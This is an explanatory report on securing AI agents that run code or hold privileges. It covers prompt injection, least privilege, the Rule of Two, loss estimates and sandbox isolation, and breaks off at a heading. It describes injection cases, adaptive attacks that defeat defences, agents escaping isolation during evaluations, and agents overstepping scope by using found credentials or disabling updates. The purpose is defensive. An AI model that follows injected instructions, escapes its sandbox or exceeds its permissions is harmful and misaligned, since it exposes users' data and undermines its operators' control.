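# Security controls for AI agents that run code, access sensitive data or hold privileges

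## What an agent's security boundary is and how it comes to be tested

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a shell, a database query or an email function. Companies use agents to repair software, sort mail, answer customers and run parts of their own computer systems. The central security control for an agent is a boundary, which is a limit on what it can read, run, contact or change, enforced by some part of the system other than the model. A file permission that denies the agent access to the payroll file is a boundary, but an instruction not to open the file is not, because the model could fail to follow it.

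Boundaries matter most for agents that run code, handle sensitive data or hold privileges over live systems, because those powers determine how much harm can follow when a boundary fails. Security engineers call the extent of that harm the blast radius, meaning everything someone can read, alter or destroy once a given boundary has failed.

### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request to document next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's words, the chat history, stored facts such as the user's location, and descriptions of the available tools. The model outputs a structured request to call the weather tool. The harness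 parses the request, runs the tool and adds the result to a list of messages. It then passes the whole list back to the model, which requests the spreadsheet tool. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its step limit.

Each tool call goes through the harness, so ordinary software can refuse it before it runs. But one approved shell command can start a program that reads files and opens connections outside the harness's monitoring, so an agent that runs code also needs a sandbox, a restricted environment cut off from the host machine. Where the check runs also matters. In all four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, the file-access check ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so nothing isolated one from the other. The agents' configuration files also held security guidance for the model,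 which later text in the conversation can override.

### Why the text an agent reads can take it over

The weak point of the loop is the message list, which holds both the user's request and everything the tools return. Tool output can include untrusted content, meaning any text, file or code that someone outside the trusted group could have written or altered.

Suppose a user asks an email agent to summarise the morning's unread messages. One of them, from an unknown sender, contains hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The harness fetches the mail and adds it to the list. The model next outputs a search of the inbox, then a call to the send function. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content as if its user had given them. The example comes from *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*,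 a brief published in June 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers.

Databases once had a similar-looking weakness called SQL injection, in which text that a stranger types into a web form runs as a database command. Engineers solved it with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of the input is the command, so that the database engine can never read the rest as one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no such fix is available for language models because they have no separate channels for instructions and data. A model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far.

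Developers label text to mark what came from the user and what came from a tool. However, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking by how a passage sounds and give its label much less weight. A preprint, *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), claims a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in current architectures. Even if the proof holds, it does not establish how rare successful attacks could become.

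A developer also cannot train the model to ignore every instruction it encounters during a task, because an agent has to read a tool's documentation to use it, and documentation consists of instructions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats prompt injection as the harmful side of a function that agents need, much as browsers need to load scripts from other sites.

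### Three causes of harm and one limit

An agent can do damage by making a mistake, as well as because an attacker has manipulated it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that takes a shared resource for a test copy, or someone else's branch of the code for its own. In both cases the agent misjudges what its action will affect, without anyone having deceived it.

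The remaining cause is an agent that understands its task but goes beyond its given scope to pursue it. gu-log (2026), a site that summarised Anthropic's account, describes an agent that comes across a credential and uses it, or deletes something that seemed to be in the way. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand), describes an agent whose instruction to maximise a system's uptime leads it to disable security updates, because updates force reboots. A United States government notice in the Federal Register (2026) similarly lists uncompromised models that still threaten a system separately from models under attack and models with a planted backdoor.

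Anthropic lists a fourth cause, a model with a goal of its own, but wrote that it did not see this in practice. The cause hardly matters for the design of a boundary. For example, a harness that refuses to send mail outside the company blocks a message whether a hidden instruction produced it, the model picked the wrong recipient, or the agent set out to ask a supplier for help that nobody had authorised.

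*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, generalises the point. It treats the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats any program it runs, and doesn't assume that the model is well-behaved or that it isn't. Trusted software called the reference monitor enforces security at the action boundary, the set of interfaces through which the agent opens files, executes commands, uses the network or changes stored state. The monitor compares each proposed action with a written policy and permits or rejects it. If it blocks a forbidden action before the action runs, no security violation has occurred, regardless of why the model proposed it.

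The paper requires that the monitor see every relevant action, that the agent be unable to bypass it, and that it withstand attack, since the model may be the attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, escaped their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* locates the weakness in infrastructure that the isolated agents shared.

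The policy also has to match its owner's intent, and a monitor cannot ensure that it does. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an update agent with broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and no rule stops it from deleting the logs because its permissions cover the deletion.

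### Rules that always hold and safeguards that usually do

The Frontier Model Forum sorts the controls around a model into two kinds. Deterministic controls are rules in ordinary software that apply the same way whatever the model has been led to attempt, such as a sandbox, a limit on which files the agent can open, or a list of addresses it may connect to. Probabilistic controls work only some of the time. They include training a model to resist injection and using classifiers, which are models that examine inputs, outputs or internal activity for signs of an attack.

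A safeguard that works 99% of the time still leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of getting through at least once. Assuming independence understates the risk, because real attackers learn from their failures. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews research in which attackers who adapted to a defence regained high success rates against detectors and against most of the published defences that steer or filter the model.

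Checks outside the model have done better so far. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, while a filter in application code let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. That test covered only the narrow task of keeping embedded secrets out of replies. *AutoDojo* (2026) compared ten defences under adaptive attack and found that some still protected the agent, especially those built into the surrounding system. This evidence is recent, though, and most published figures for system-level defences come from fixed sets of attacks that predate the defence.

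The Forum advises against relying on detection alone to secure agents, but it does not advise dropping detection, and there are decent reasons to keep it as a second layer. Deterministic rules strict enough to stop every attack would also stop much of the useful work. An agent that answers customers has to be able to write to them, and a rule that permits this cannot distinguish a helpful reply from a harmful one, though a classifier sometimes can. As David C notes, attackers also need several tries to refine an attack, so a log of failed tool calls may reveal an attack early.

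Classifiers are also useful against an agent's mistakes and overreach, because no adversary is searching for the classifier's blind spots. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, sparing the user most of the approval prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic's figures, which show that the classifier wrongly flags 0.4% of ordinary actions and misses 17% of overeager ones. Catching about five in six overeager actions with so few false alarms is worthwhile. But the classifier would be a poor sole defence for a production database, and Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

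Anthropic made auto mode the default in most Claude Code plans from 14 August 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Less than two weeks later, a security researcher published attacks on it that worked in three or four runs out of five. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley) compares these results with an outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, in which no injection succeeded across 72 scenarios run ten times each. Five runs of an attack are too few to estimate its success rate, but they show that the rate is not zero.

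### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Two older ideas from computer security describe a good boundary. The first is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires, and only for as long as it needs it. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among their principles for designing secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They justified it mainly as a way to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it suits agents, whose failures often involve no attacker.

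Agents make the principle harder to apply. The maker of a phone app knows what the app does and can list its permissions once, but an agent gets its task from a user's written request, and the right permissions depend on that request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is a site where programmers share code and track bugs). For this request, the agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but not access anything else on the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change. By then the agent may have read text from strangers, which should not influence the new permissions.

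The other idea is the confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because it had permission to write in that directory. The compiler had authority from both its owner and its user, but no way to specify which it was using.

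The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an organisation that lets an agent manage procurement. To save effort, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only on the day of deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

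Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a separate token for each file, which both identifies the file and authorises the write, so that the compiler handles a user's request with only that user's authority. David C doubts that any such remedy can fix the problem in a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". He instead passes on the rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, an agent reading a stranger's email would have only the privileges its owner would give that stranger.

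### A repair agent

A hypothetical software company runs a repair agent. The agent reads bug reports from a page where anyone can post. It writes a fix and runs the tests, looks up the records of affected customers to see what went wrong for them, and deploys the fix to the live service.

All three causes of harm can affect the repair agent. A bug report may contain a hidden instruction to copy customer records into the public reply. The agent may mistake the live database for the test copy and clear it before a test run. Or a deployment may fail because a permission is missing, and the agent may find an administrator's key in a configuration file and use it. The repair agent is also a confused deputy, because it can see customer records and change the live service, which the stranger who files a report has no right to do. Under David C's rule, the agent would have to give up both powers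 before opening the report.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and by that advice the company should not run this agent. If it does, the company's exposure depends on how much the agent can reach when a boundary fails. Permission to query the whole table puts every customer at risk each time the agent reads a report, so limiting the agent to the one customer record it needs for a bug would limit the risk to that record.

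## Working out what a boundary failure would cost

A company can decide how much protection an agent needs by working out what it would lose if a boundary failed. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a prompt injection that does little damage in a tightly sandboxed agent with few tools, but could leak data or change systems without permission in an agent with broad access to files and stored credentials.

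### How code, data and privileges raise the loss

An agent with a fixed set of tools can do only what those tools allow. If its tools only search a mailbox and draft replies, an attacker who hijacks it with a hidden sentence can only search that mailbox and draft replies. Once the agent can run code, the same sentence can make it run any computation the machine permits. It can also give the attacker a foothold, a program that stays on the machine after the task ends and from which the attacker can try to reach other machines. The damage depends on where the code runs. In a sandbox that holds nothing of value and that the company deletes after each task, the company loses the staff time it takes to investigate. On a developer's laptop, the code can reach whatever the developer's account can reach.

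A company can rebuild a sandbox or restore a database from a backup, but it cannot take back a customer's medical history once a stranger has copied it. The harm therefore depends on how many records the agent could reach and how sensitive they are. Detection helps only if it comes before the data leaves, and data can leave in many ways. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that any tool able to make a web request can send out stolen data, even if the request only loads an image. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents also attract attackers because they gather users' prompts, an organisation's stored documents and the keys to connected services in one place.

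An agent with production privileges, meaning permission to change live systems, can also harm the people and companies that depend on those systems. A bad deployment can reach every customer of a service within minutes, and an agent can make changes faster than anyone can read them. The harm grows until somebody notices, and although the company can often reverse the change, it cannot restore the business its customers lost in the meantime.

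Any two of these conditions together can cause more damage than the sum of what each would cause alone. An agent that looks up customer records through a query tool may disclose them one at a time, with a log entry for each. If it can also run code, a short script can copy the whole table and change its format so that a filter for card numbers doesn't detect them. If an agent can run code and has production privileges, a script can repeat one bad change on every server, and any foothold an attacker gains is inside the live service.

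The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a case that combines sensitive data with production privileges. An organisation uses an agent to sort support tickets and retrieve account details. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without a thorough review and gives the component broad access at start-up. Because the agent relies on stored authorisation decisions, an attacker who compromises the component can use account-management functions that should require a new check for every request. The organisation's agents are poorly separated, so the attacker can also move to those that handle billing and refunds. The organisation suffers both a data breach and financial manipulation.

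### A formula for the expected loss

A company can put a price on these differences by multiplying four numbers:

**expected yearly loss = tasks per year × share of tasks with hostile content × share of those that hijack the agent × loss per hijacking**

Suppose, with invented figures, that the repair agent handles 24,000 tasks a year from public bug reports, and that 1 in 1,000, or 24 a year, contains hostile content. If 5% of those attacks succeed, the company can expect 1.2 hijackings a year. A 5% success rate corresponds to a detector that stops 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web application security.

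Suppose first that the agent can only run code in a disposable sandbox, and that each hijacking costs $2,000 in staff time. The expected loss is 1.2 × $2,000 = $2,400 a year, or 10 cents a task.

If the agent can read all 40,000 customer records and each disclosed record costs the company $100, a hijacking that exposes every record costs $4 million. This adds $4.8 million a year to the expected loss. If the agent can also deploy to the live service, a hijacking might cause an eight-hour outage at $50,000 an hour, or $400,000 each time, which adds $480,000 a year. With all three conditions present, the expected loss is about $5.28 million a year, or $220 a task.

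The chance of a hijacking is the same in each case, and only the agent's access differs. A classifier that halved the attack success rate would save the company about $2.64 million a year, but one successful attack could still cost $4.4 million. Reducing the number of records the agent can access lowers both the average yearly loss and the worst-case loss.

These totals assume that every hijacking does all the damage it can. Some attackers would do less, and a second theft of the same records would probably cost less than the first. But adding the three losses together leaves out the extra damage the conditions cause in combination.

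The figure of 1.2 is also an average. If attacks were independent, about three years in ten would pass without a hijacking, so one such year is weak evidence that the company overestimated the risk.

### What the formula leaves out

Attacks tend to cluster. Anyone can post to the bug page, so an attacker who finds wording that works can post it again, and the same wording may work on other companies' agents built on the same model. Suppose attackers hijack the repair agent twelve times in one year and never in the next nine. The average is still 1.2 a year, but the company has to survive a year with as many as twelve outages.

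The formula also covers only losses that begin with hostile content. Losses from the agent's own mistakes, such as clearing the live database, need a separate term: tasks × share with a damaging mistake × loss per mistake. If the repair agent mistakenly caused an eight-hour outage in one task in 10,000 (another invented rate), it would cause 2.4 such outages a year, at a total cost of $960,000. That is twice the cost of the outages from hijackings, and defences against prompt injection would not reduce it.

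The rates are very uncertain. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, reviews *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attackers who could adapt to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and participants in a competition with a $20,000 prize fund defeated all 12.

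If the attack success rate were 90% instead of 5%, the repair agent's expected loss would rise from $5.28 million to about $95 million a year. The 90% rate comes from determined people who could keep trying, so it is probably too high for the average hostile bug report. But 5% could be far too low for an attacker with a reason to target this company.

It therefore makes sense to run the calculation with both a low and a high rate and see whether the decision changes. The version of the repair agent that can reach only a disposable sandbox would cost $43,200 a year even at a rate of 90%, so the company could approve it without knowing the true rate, but it could not do that for the version with full access. The loss per hijacking is the easiest of the four numbers to estimate, because a company can count its records and knows roughly what an hour of downtime costs.

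### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers also use rules that need only a list of what the agent can do, without any rates. In June 2025, Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it out.

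One of Willison's examples is a connector that let agents use GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An agent using it could read public issues, which anyone can write, read private code, and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that could reveal what it had read. Willison lists more than a dozen other products in which researchers found attacks of this kind, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google Bard. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route data could leave by. However, a user who combines tools from several vendors may recreate the trifecta, and no single vendor can prevent that.

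The trifecta covers only data theft, so it does not flag an agent that an attacker could trick into deleting a live database. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, extends the idea to changes as well. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
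- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three in one session, the agent should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs some other reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical email assistant that receives a hidden instruction to forward private mail. The developer can block the attack by removing or restricting any one property. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so the instruction never reaches the model. Without B, it runs in a test environment with no real mail to steal. To restrict C, the developer lets it send mail only to trusted recipients, or has a person check each draft.

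Each choice gives up something different, and the right one depends on the job. The travel assistant in Meta's example has to search the web and use personal details, so a person confirms every booking or payment. A research assistant that fills in forms on arbitrary websites keeps A and C, and runs in a sandboxed browser without the user's logged-in sessions. An internal coding agent keeps B and C because it changes production systems, so its developers filter what it reads by author.

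Meta took the rule's name and form from Chromium, the open-source browser project behind Google Chrome. *The Rule Of 2*, a page in *Chromium Docs* that Willison (2025) dates to 2019, allows code to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. An unsafe language does not prevent memory errors, which an attacker can exploit to take over a program. As of March 2019, all but about five of Chromium's 130 public critical-severity bugs were plainly due to such errors. Developers can comply by rewriting the code in a safe language, running it in a sandbox, or proving cryptographically that the input comes from a source they trust. Chromium's security team generally refuses new features that combine all three, though it admits that some older code still does.

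A browser developer can replace an unsafe parser with one written in a safe language, but an agent developer has no model that is immune to prompt injection. In Chromium's terms, every agent already uses the unsafe language, so its developer can give it either untrusted input or high privilege, but not both. David C's rule about dropping privileges offers much the same choice. Meta's rule is looser because it splits privilege into two properties and lets an agent that reads untrusted input keep one of them.

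### Where the rule falls short

The rule's properties do not match the three conditions one for one. Sensitive data falls under B. Production privileges fall under both B and C, since a live service is a sensitive system and the agent can change it. Running code can give the agent B or C, depending on the machine, but is not itself one of the properties. A shell on a connected laptop with saved keys gives the agent both, while a shell in a sealed, empty sandbox gives it access to nothing that matters. Property A matches none of the conditions because it affects how often someone hijacks the agent, not how much damage each hijacking does.

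The repair agent has all three properties, so under the rule it may not run unsupervised. Removing its access to the customer records would not change that, because its access to the live service would still give it property B.

The main objection to the rule is based on this last point, which readers can easily miss. Willison welcomed the rule because it covers harm beyond data theft, and he judged it the best practical advice available while no defence against injection is reliable. He later objected that its diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent that reads a stranger's text and can change things may do harm even if it sees no private data.

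One of the rule's designers accepted the criticism. He replied that the rule is a minimum for preventing the worst results of prompt injection and is not enough to make an agent secure, and the diagram's label became "lower risk". Meta's side also clarified that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter to its user's security. This answers the objection in principle, but it relies heavily on the developer to judge which systems are sensitive.

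Agents with other pairs of properties can do harm too. An agent with A and B may be unable to send or change anything, yet still give its user a false summary that an attacker planted. An agent with B and C can wreck a production system by mistake, even without reading hostile text. Meta warns that the rule does not deal adequately with agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and that human approval fails when a user confirms a warning without reading it. The company presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

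### Whether to keep agents to low-risk work

The low-risk advice that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published on 1 May 2026 is stricter than Meta's rule. They also advised organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. An organisation should begin with clearly defined tasks, widen the agent's access in stages, and withdraw it after failures. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified on 10 September, keeps the low-risk advice.

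The agencies sort the risks into five categories, which bear on different parts of the loss estimate:

- **Privilege risks** arise when an agent has more access than it needs, which raises the loss per failure.
- **Design and configuration risks**, such as a permission check that runs only at start-up, let a single compromise spread further.
- **Behaviour risks** include an agent that pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, so they add losses that need no attacker.
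- **Structural risks** come from the connections between agents and tools. In the agencies' example, a small flaw in how agents hand over work overloads the system, and agents begin to accept each other's false outputs as true. Failures of this kind are correlated, so a yearly average understates how bad one year can be.
- **Accountability risks** arise when several agents contribute to one decision, such as approving a payment, and scattered logs hide which of them went wrong. Slower diagnosis can mean a longer and more expensive failure.

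There is a case for wider use. *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, calls the agencies' approach cautious and suggests that organisations consider it alongside their business priorities, the pace of innovation and their tolerance for risk. The Frontier Model Forum notes that restricting an agent's scope may make it less useful, and leaves the trade-off to deployers.

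The Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) wrote on 22 June that attackers already use AI to move faster, so defenders should build AI tools into their security operations to find vulnerabilities earlier, watch for unusual behaviour and respond more quickly. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* that the same statement told organisations to limit unnecessary access and isolate systems that don't need to be connected.

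The May and June advice is compatible for some tools. A program that searches a company's own code for flaws can work on a copy, without access to customer data or the live service. But an agent that responds to an attack by shutting down accounts or servers needs production privileges, so its task is not low-risk. The May guidance also doesn't quantify the harm of doing without an agent, such as security flaws that stay open because nobody had time to fix them.

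Using the invented figures, the repair agent with full access would have to be worth $220 more per task than the next best alternative to cover its expected losses from hijacking. If it had access only to a disposable sandbox, that amount would fall to 10 cents. The company could therefore let the agent write and test fixes in the sandbox, and have its engineers look up customers and deploy the fixes. This would be much closer to the agencies' advice than giving the agent full access.

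If the company does grant more access, it needs at least the extra control this table lists for each condition. The costs come from the invented example and cover only hijackings.

| Condition | Added cost per year | Minimum extra control |
|---|---|---|
| Running untrusted code | $2,400 in a disposable sandbox; elsewhere, the value of whatever the machine can reach | A sandbox with no secrets inside and a short list of permitted outside connections |
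| Handling sensitive data | $4.8 million with 40,000 records in reach | Access to only the records the task needs, and a check on whatever leaves |
| Holding production privileges | $480,000 for eight-hour outages | Narrow, short-lived permissions, human approval for changes that are hard to undo, and a tested way to reverse the rest |
| All three, with untrusted content in the same session | About $5.28 million, before any compounding | Supervision of every consequential action, or separate sessions that each lack one of Meta's properties |

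## Isolating the code the agent runs

The repair agent's expected loss of 10 cents a task is based on the assumption that hijacked code cannot leave its sandbox. How likely the code is to escape depends on what the sandbox shares with the host machine and how the company sets it up.

### Why the agent's code counts as hostile

An agent's code may be unsafe even when its user is trusted, because the model writes the code after reading bug reports, web pages and tool output, any of which may contain hidden instructions. The harness cannot control a program once it has started, so NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends enforcing limits in the operating system, where they cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

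A package is ready-made code that programmers download from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Installing one runs a stranger's code with the user's privileges, according to *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of UT Austin course slides.

Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register the invented name. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and 104 of the invented names were common to all five models. Few people have exploited this so far, as only about 1% of the invented names were registered within six months. But at least 23 names that the models suggested had once hosted malware, which the registries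 had since removed.

Attackers also imitate or take over packages that people already use. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes 19 npm packages that posed as popular tools, including AI coding assistants, and stole credentials. In May 2026, attackers put credential-stealing code into genuine packages from TanStack, Mistral AI and other developers. The campaign affected more than 170 packages, according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). The malicious TanStack versions carried valid provenance, a signed record of how a project built its package, so an agent that checked both the name and the signature would still have installed them.

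The safest assumption is that an attacker wrote everything that runs in the sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, is designed on the assumption that an attacker has full control inside it.

### Restrictions on a process

The lightest sandbox is an ordinary process restricted by the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs use system calls to request files, memory and network connections from the kernel, which refuses some of these requests when they come from a sandboxed process. On Linux, namespaces give a process its own view of the machine's files, network and other processes. Seccomp blocks chosen system calls, and Landlock lets a program without administrator rights limit which files and network ports it can use. Apple's Seatbelt applies similar restrictions on macOS.

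The process still shares a kernel with the host. A flaw in any part of the kernel that can be reached through the system calls the policy still allows may give an attacker control of the entire machine. Even without such a flaw, a careless policy that leaves the user's home folder readable lets the code read the keys stored there.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox of this type, published in May 2026 for agents on developers' machines. The sandbox needs no administrator rights. Before the untrusted program starts, Sandlock gives the kernel every rule it can set in advance, such as which folders the program may read. Landlock and seccomp then enforce those rules.

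Other decisions depend on values that exist only while the program runs, such as the address it is about to contact. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor process outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy, and uses it to make the connection itself, so the program cannot substitute another address after the check. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce a rule reliably, Sandlock rejects the operation. Sandlock will not run on Linux versions older than 6.12, which lack some of the Landlock features it needs.

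Sandlock can divide a task into stages with different permissions. One stage might read private data without network access and pass its result to another stage that has network access but cannot open the data. Wang and Zheng caution that Sandlock limits what each stage can do, but not what a stage writes to the next one.

On a Linux workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time. Docker, a container system, took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run a trivial command. The Redis database handled 75,200 writes a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within measurement noise, while Docker reached about 76% of the unsandboxed speed. Once a program was running, Sandlock's main overhead was about 35 microseconds per round trip for network messages that go through its supervisor.

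Sandlock also passed all ten of its developers' checks, which included blocking a read outside the permitted folders and refusing a connection to an unlisted address. The checks show that the rules work as written, but nobody tried to bypass them. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock isn't meant to defend against kernel flaws, and they recommend a microVM where customers who might attack each other share a machine.

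### Containers and gVisor

A container bundles a program with its own copies of the files and libraries it needs, but the program still runs on the host's kernel. The container uses namespaces and seccomp, as well as control groups, which cap memory and processor time.

Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, list seven flaws from 2022 to 2024 that let code escape from containers. They include Dirty Pipe, in the Linux kernel, and Leaky Vessels, in runc, the program that starts containers. An attacker therefore needs only one flaw, in either the kernel or the container software, to escape. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which makes a competing product, so they have an interest in stressing containers' weaknesses, but the flaws are publicly documented.

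Containers add little overhead once they are running. *Nexus* (2026) compared the same service inside and outside Docker and found that Docker added between 0.026 and 1.187 milliseconds to the typical request, with no clear difference in memory use. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that a host can usually run more containers than virtual machines because each virtual machine needs memory for its own operating system.

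Google's gVisor is an ordinary program that does the work of a kernel between the container and the host. It intercepts the container's system calls, handles them itself, and makes a more limited set of calls to the host kernel. An attacker would usually have to break gVisor and then find a flaw in the host kernel that gVisor's own calls can reach.

Sandboxed programs on the same machine still share the host kernel, and they can detect each other's activity through it. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one program beside up to seven others that used memory heavily. The program slowed down under gVisor, which repeatedly requested memory from the host kernel. Under Firecracker, a microVM, its speed stayed steady after start-up.

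gVisor's cost depends on how often a program calls the kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, reports 2 to 5 extra milliseconds to open a connection and 20–40% slower sequential file reads. Neither delayed the agents noticeably, since each model response took between half a second and three seconds. Programs that make many system calls suffer more. In Moore and Zenla's tests, a web server benchmark took 220 milliseconds under gVisor and 15 under Docker. Some programs also fail because gVisor does not support every system call, as *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes.

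### MicroVMs and separate machines

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. If an attacker exploits a flaw in that kernel, they control the microVM but not the host. To get out, they need a second flaw, in the hypervisor (the software that divides the hardware between virtual machines) or in the program that manages the microVM.

Firecracker, which Amazon built to run customers' code on its Lambda service, reduces the chance of such a flaw by emulating very little hardware. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) explains that Firecracker keeps network and storage devices but drops features such as USB and graphics support. Kata Containers gives ordinary containers the same kind of protection by running them inside lightweight virtual machines.

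The separation is incomplete. Both systems commonly use KVM, a hypervisor built into the Linux kernel, so an attacker can still reach some host kernel code. Moore and Zenla cite research that attacked Kata and Firecracker through the operations they forward to the host. MicroVMs on one machine also share a processor, which can leak information through timing.

MicroVMs need memory for each extra kernel and run some workloads slowly. Moore and Zenla's results imply that compiling the Linux kernel took at least 1.6 times as long in Kata as in Docker. Kata matched Docker on pure calculation, but Firecracker ran at half the speed, which they attributed to how its container software used the processors. MicroVMs built on KVM also need hardware support that many rented cloud machines do not offer. Amazon rents out whole physical servers that do offer it, but Moore and Zenla found that prices started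 at more than $4 an hour, compared with less than a cent for the smallest virtual machine.

The strongest option is a separate machine, preferably in a separate cloud account. A separate account divides permissions as well as hardware, so a key stolen from the agent's account should not work in the production account. The two sides still share any network, service or login that connects them, and an attacker could cross over if any one of these is too permissive. Shared infrastructure was also the weak point in the OpenAI escape of July 2026. A full cloud machine can take minutes to start, so it suits whole jobs better than single commands.

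### How much start-up time matters

Published start-up times for the same software differ widely:

| Sandbox | Start-up given by Wang and Zheng | Start-up measured by Moore and Zenla |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | about 6 ms | not tested |
| Bubblewrap (namespaces and seccomp) | about 30 ms | not tested |
| Docker | about 300 ms | 572 ms |
| gVisor | about 200 ms | 684 ms |
| Kata Containers | not listed | 1,913 ms |
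| Firecracker | about 100 ms | 2,422 ms |

Firecracker starts faster than Docker in one column and four times slower in the other. Moore and Zenla timed everything up to a running container, on one machine, whereas many Firecracker figures cover only the virtual machine's boot time. Wang and Zheng ran experiments only on Sandlock and Docker, so their figures for other products are rough guides. A company comparing products should time the whole path from request to first command on its own hardware.

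A company can limit the effect of even the slowest startup time, Firecracker's 2.4 seconds, by using one microVM for a whole session. If an agent runs 30 commands in a minute, starting a new Docker container for each would take about 17 seconds in total at Moore and Zenla's speed, and Sandlock would take about a fifth of a second. A single Firecracker microVM could run all 30 commands after one delay of 2.4 seconds. The company can hide even that delay by starting some microVMs in advance.

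Inconvenience may be the bigger obstacle. In an informal survey by Prasakis, only 26 of 68 people who used coding agents were running them in a sandbox, and 35 had never done so. The 33 who had complained most often about networking and having to set up their tools again. Prasakis recruited many respondents through his own contacts and university, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere.

### Choosing a level

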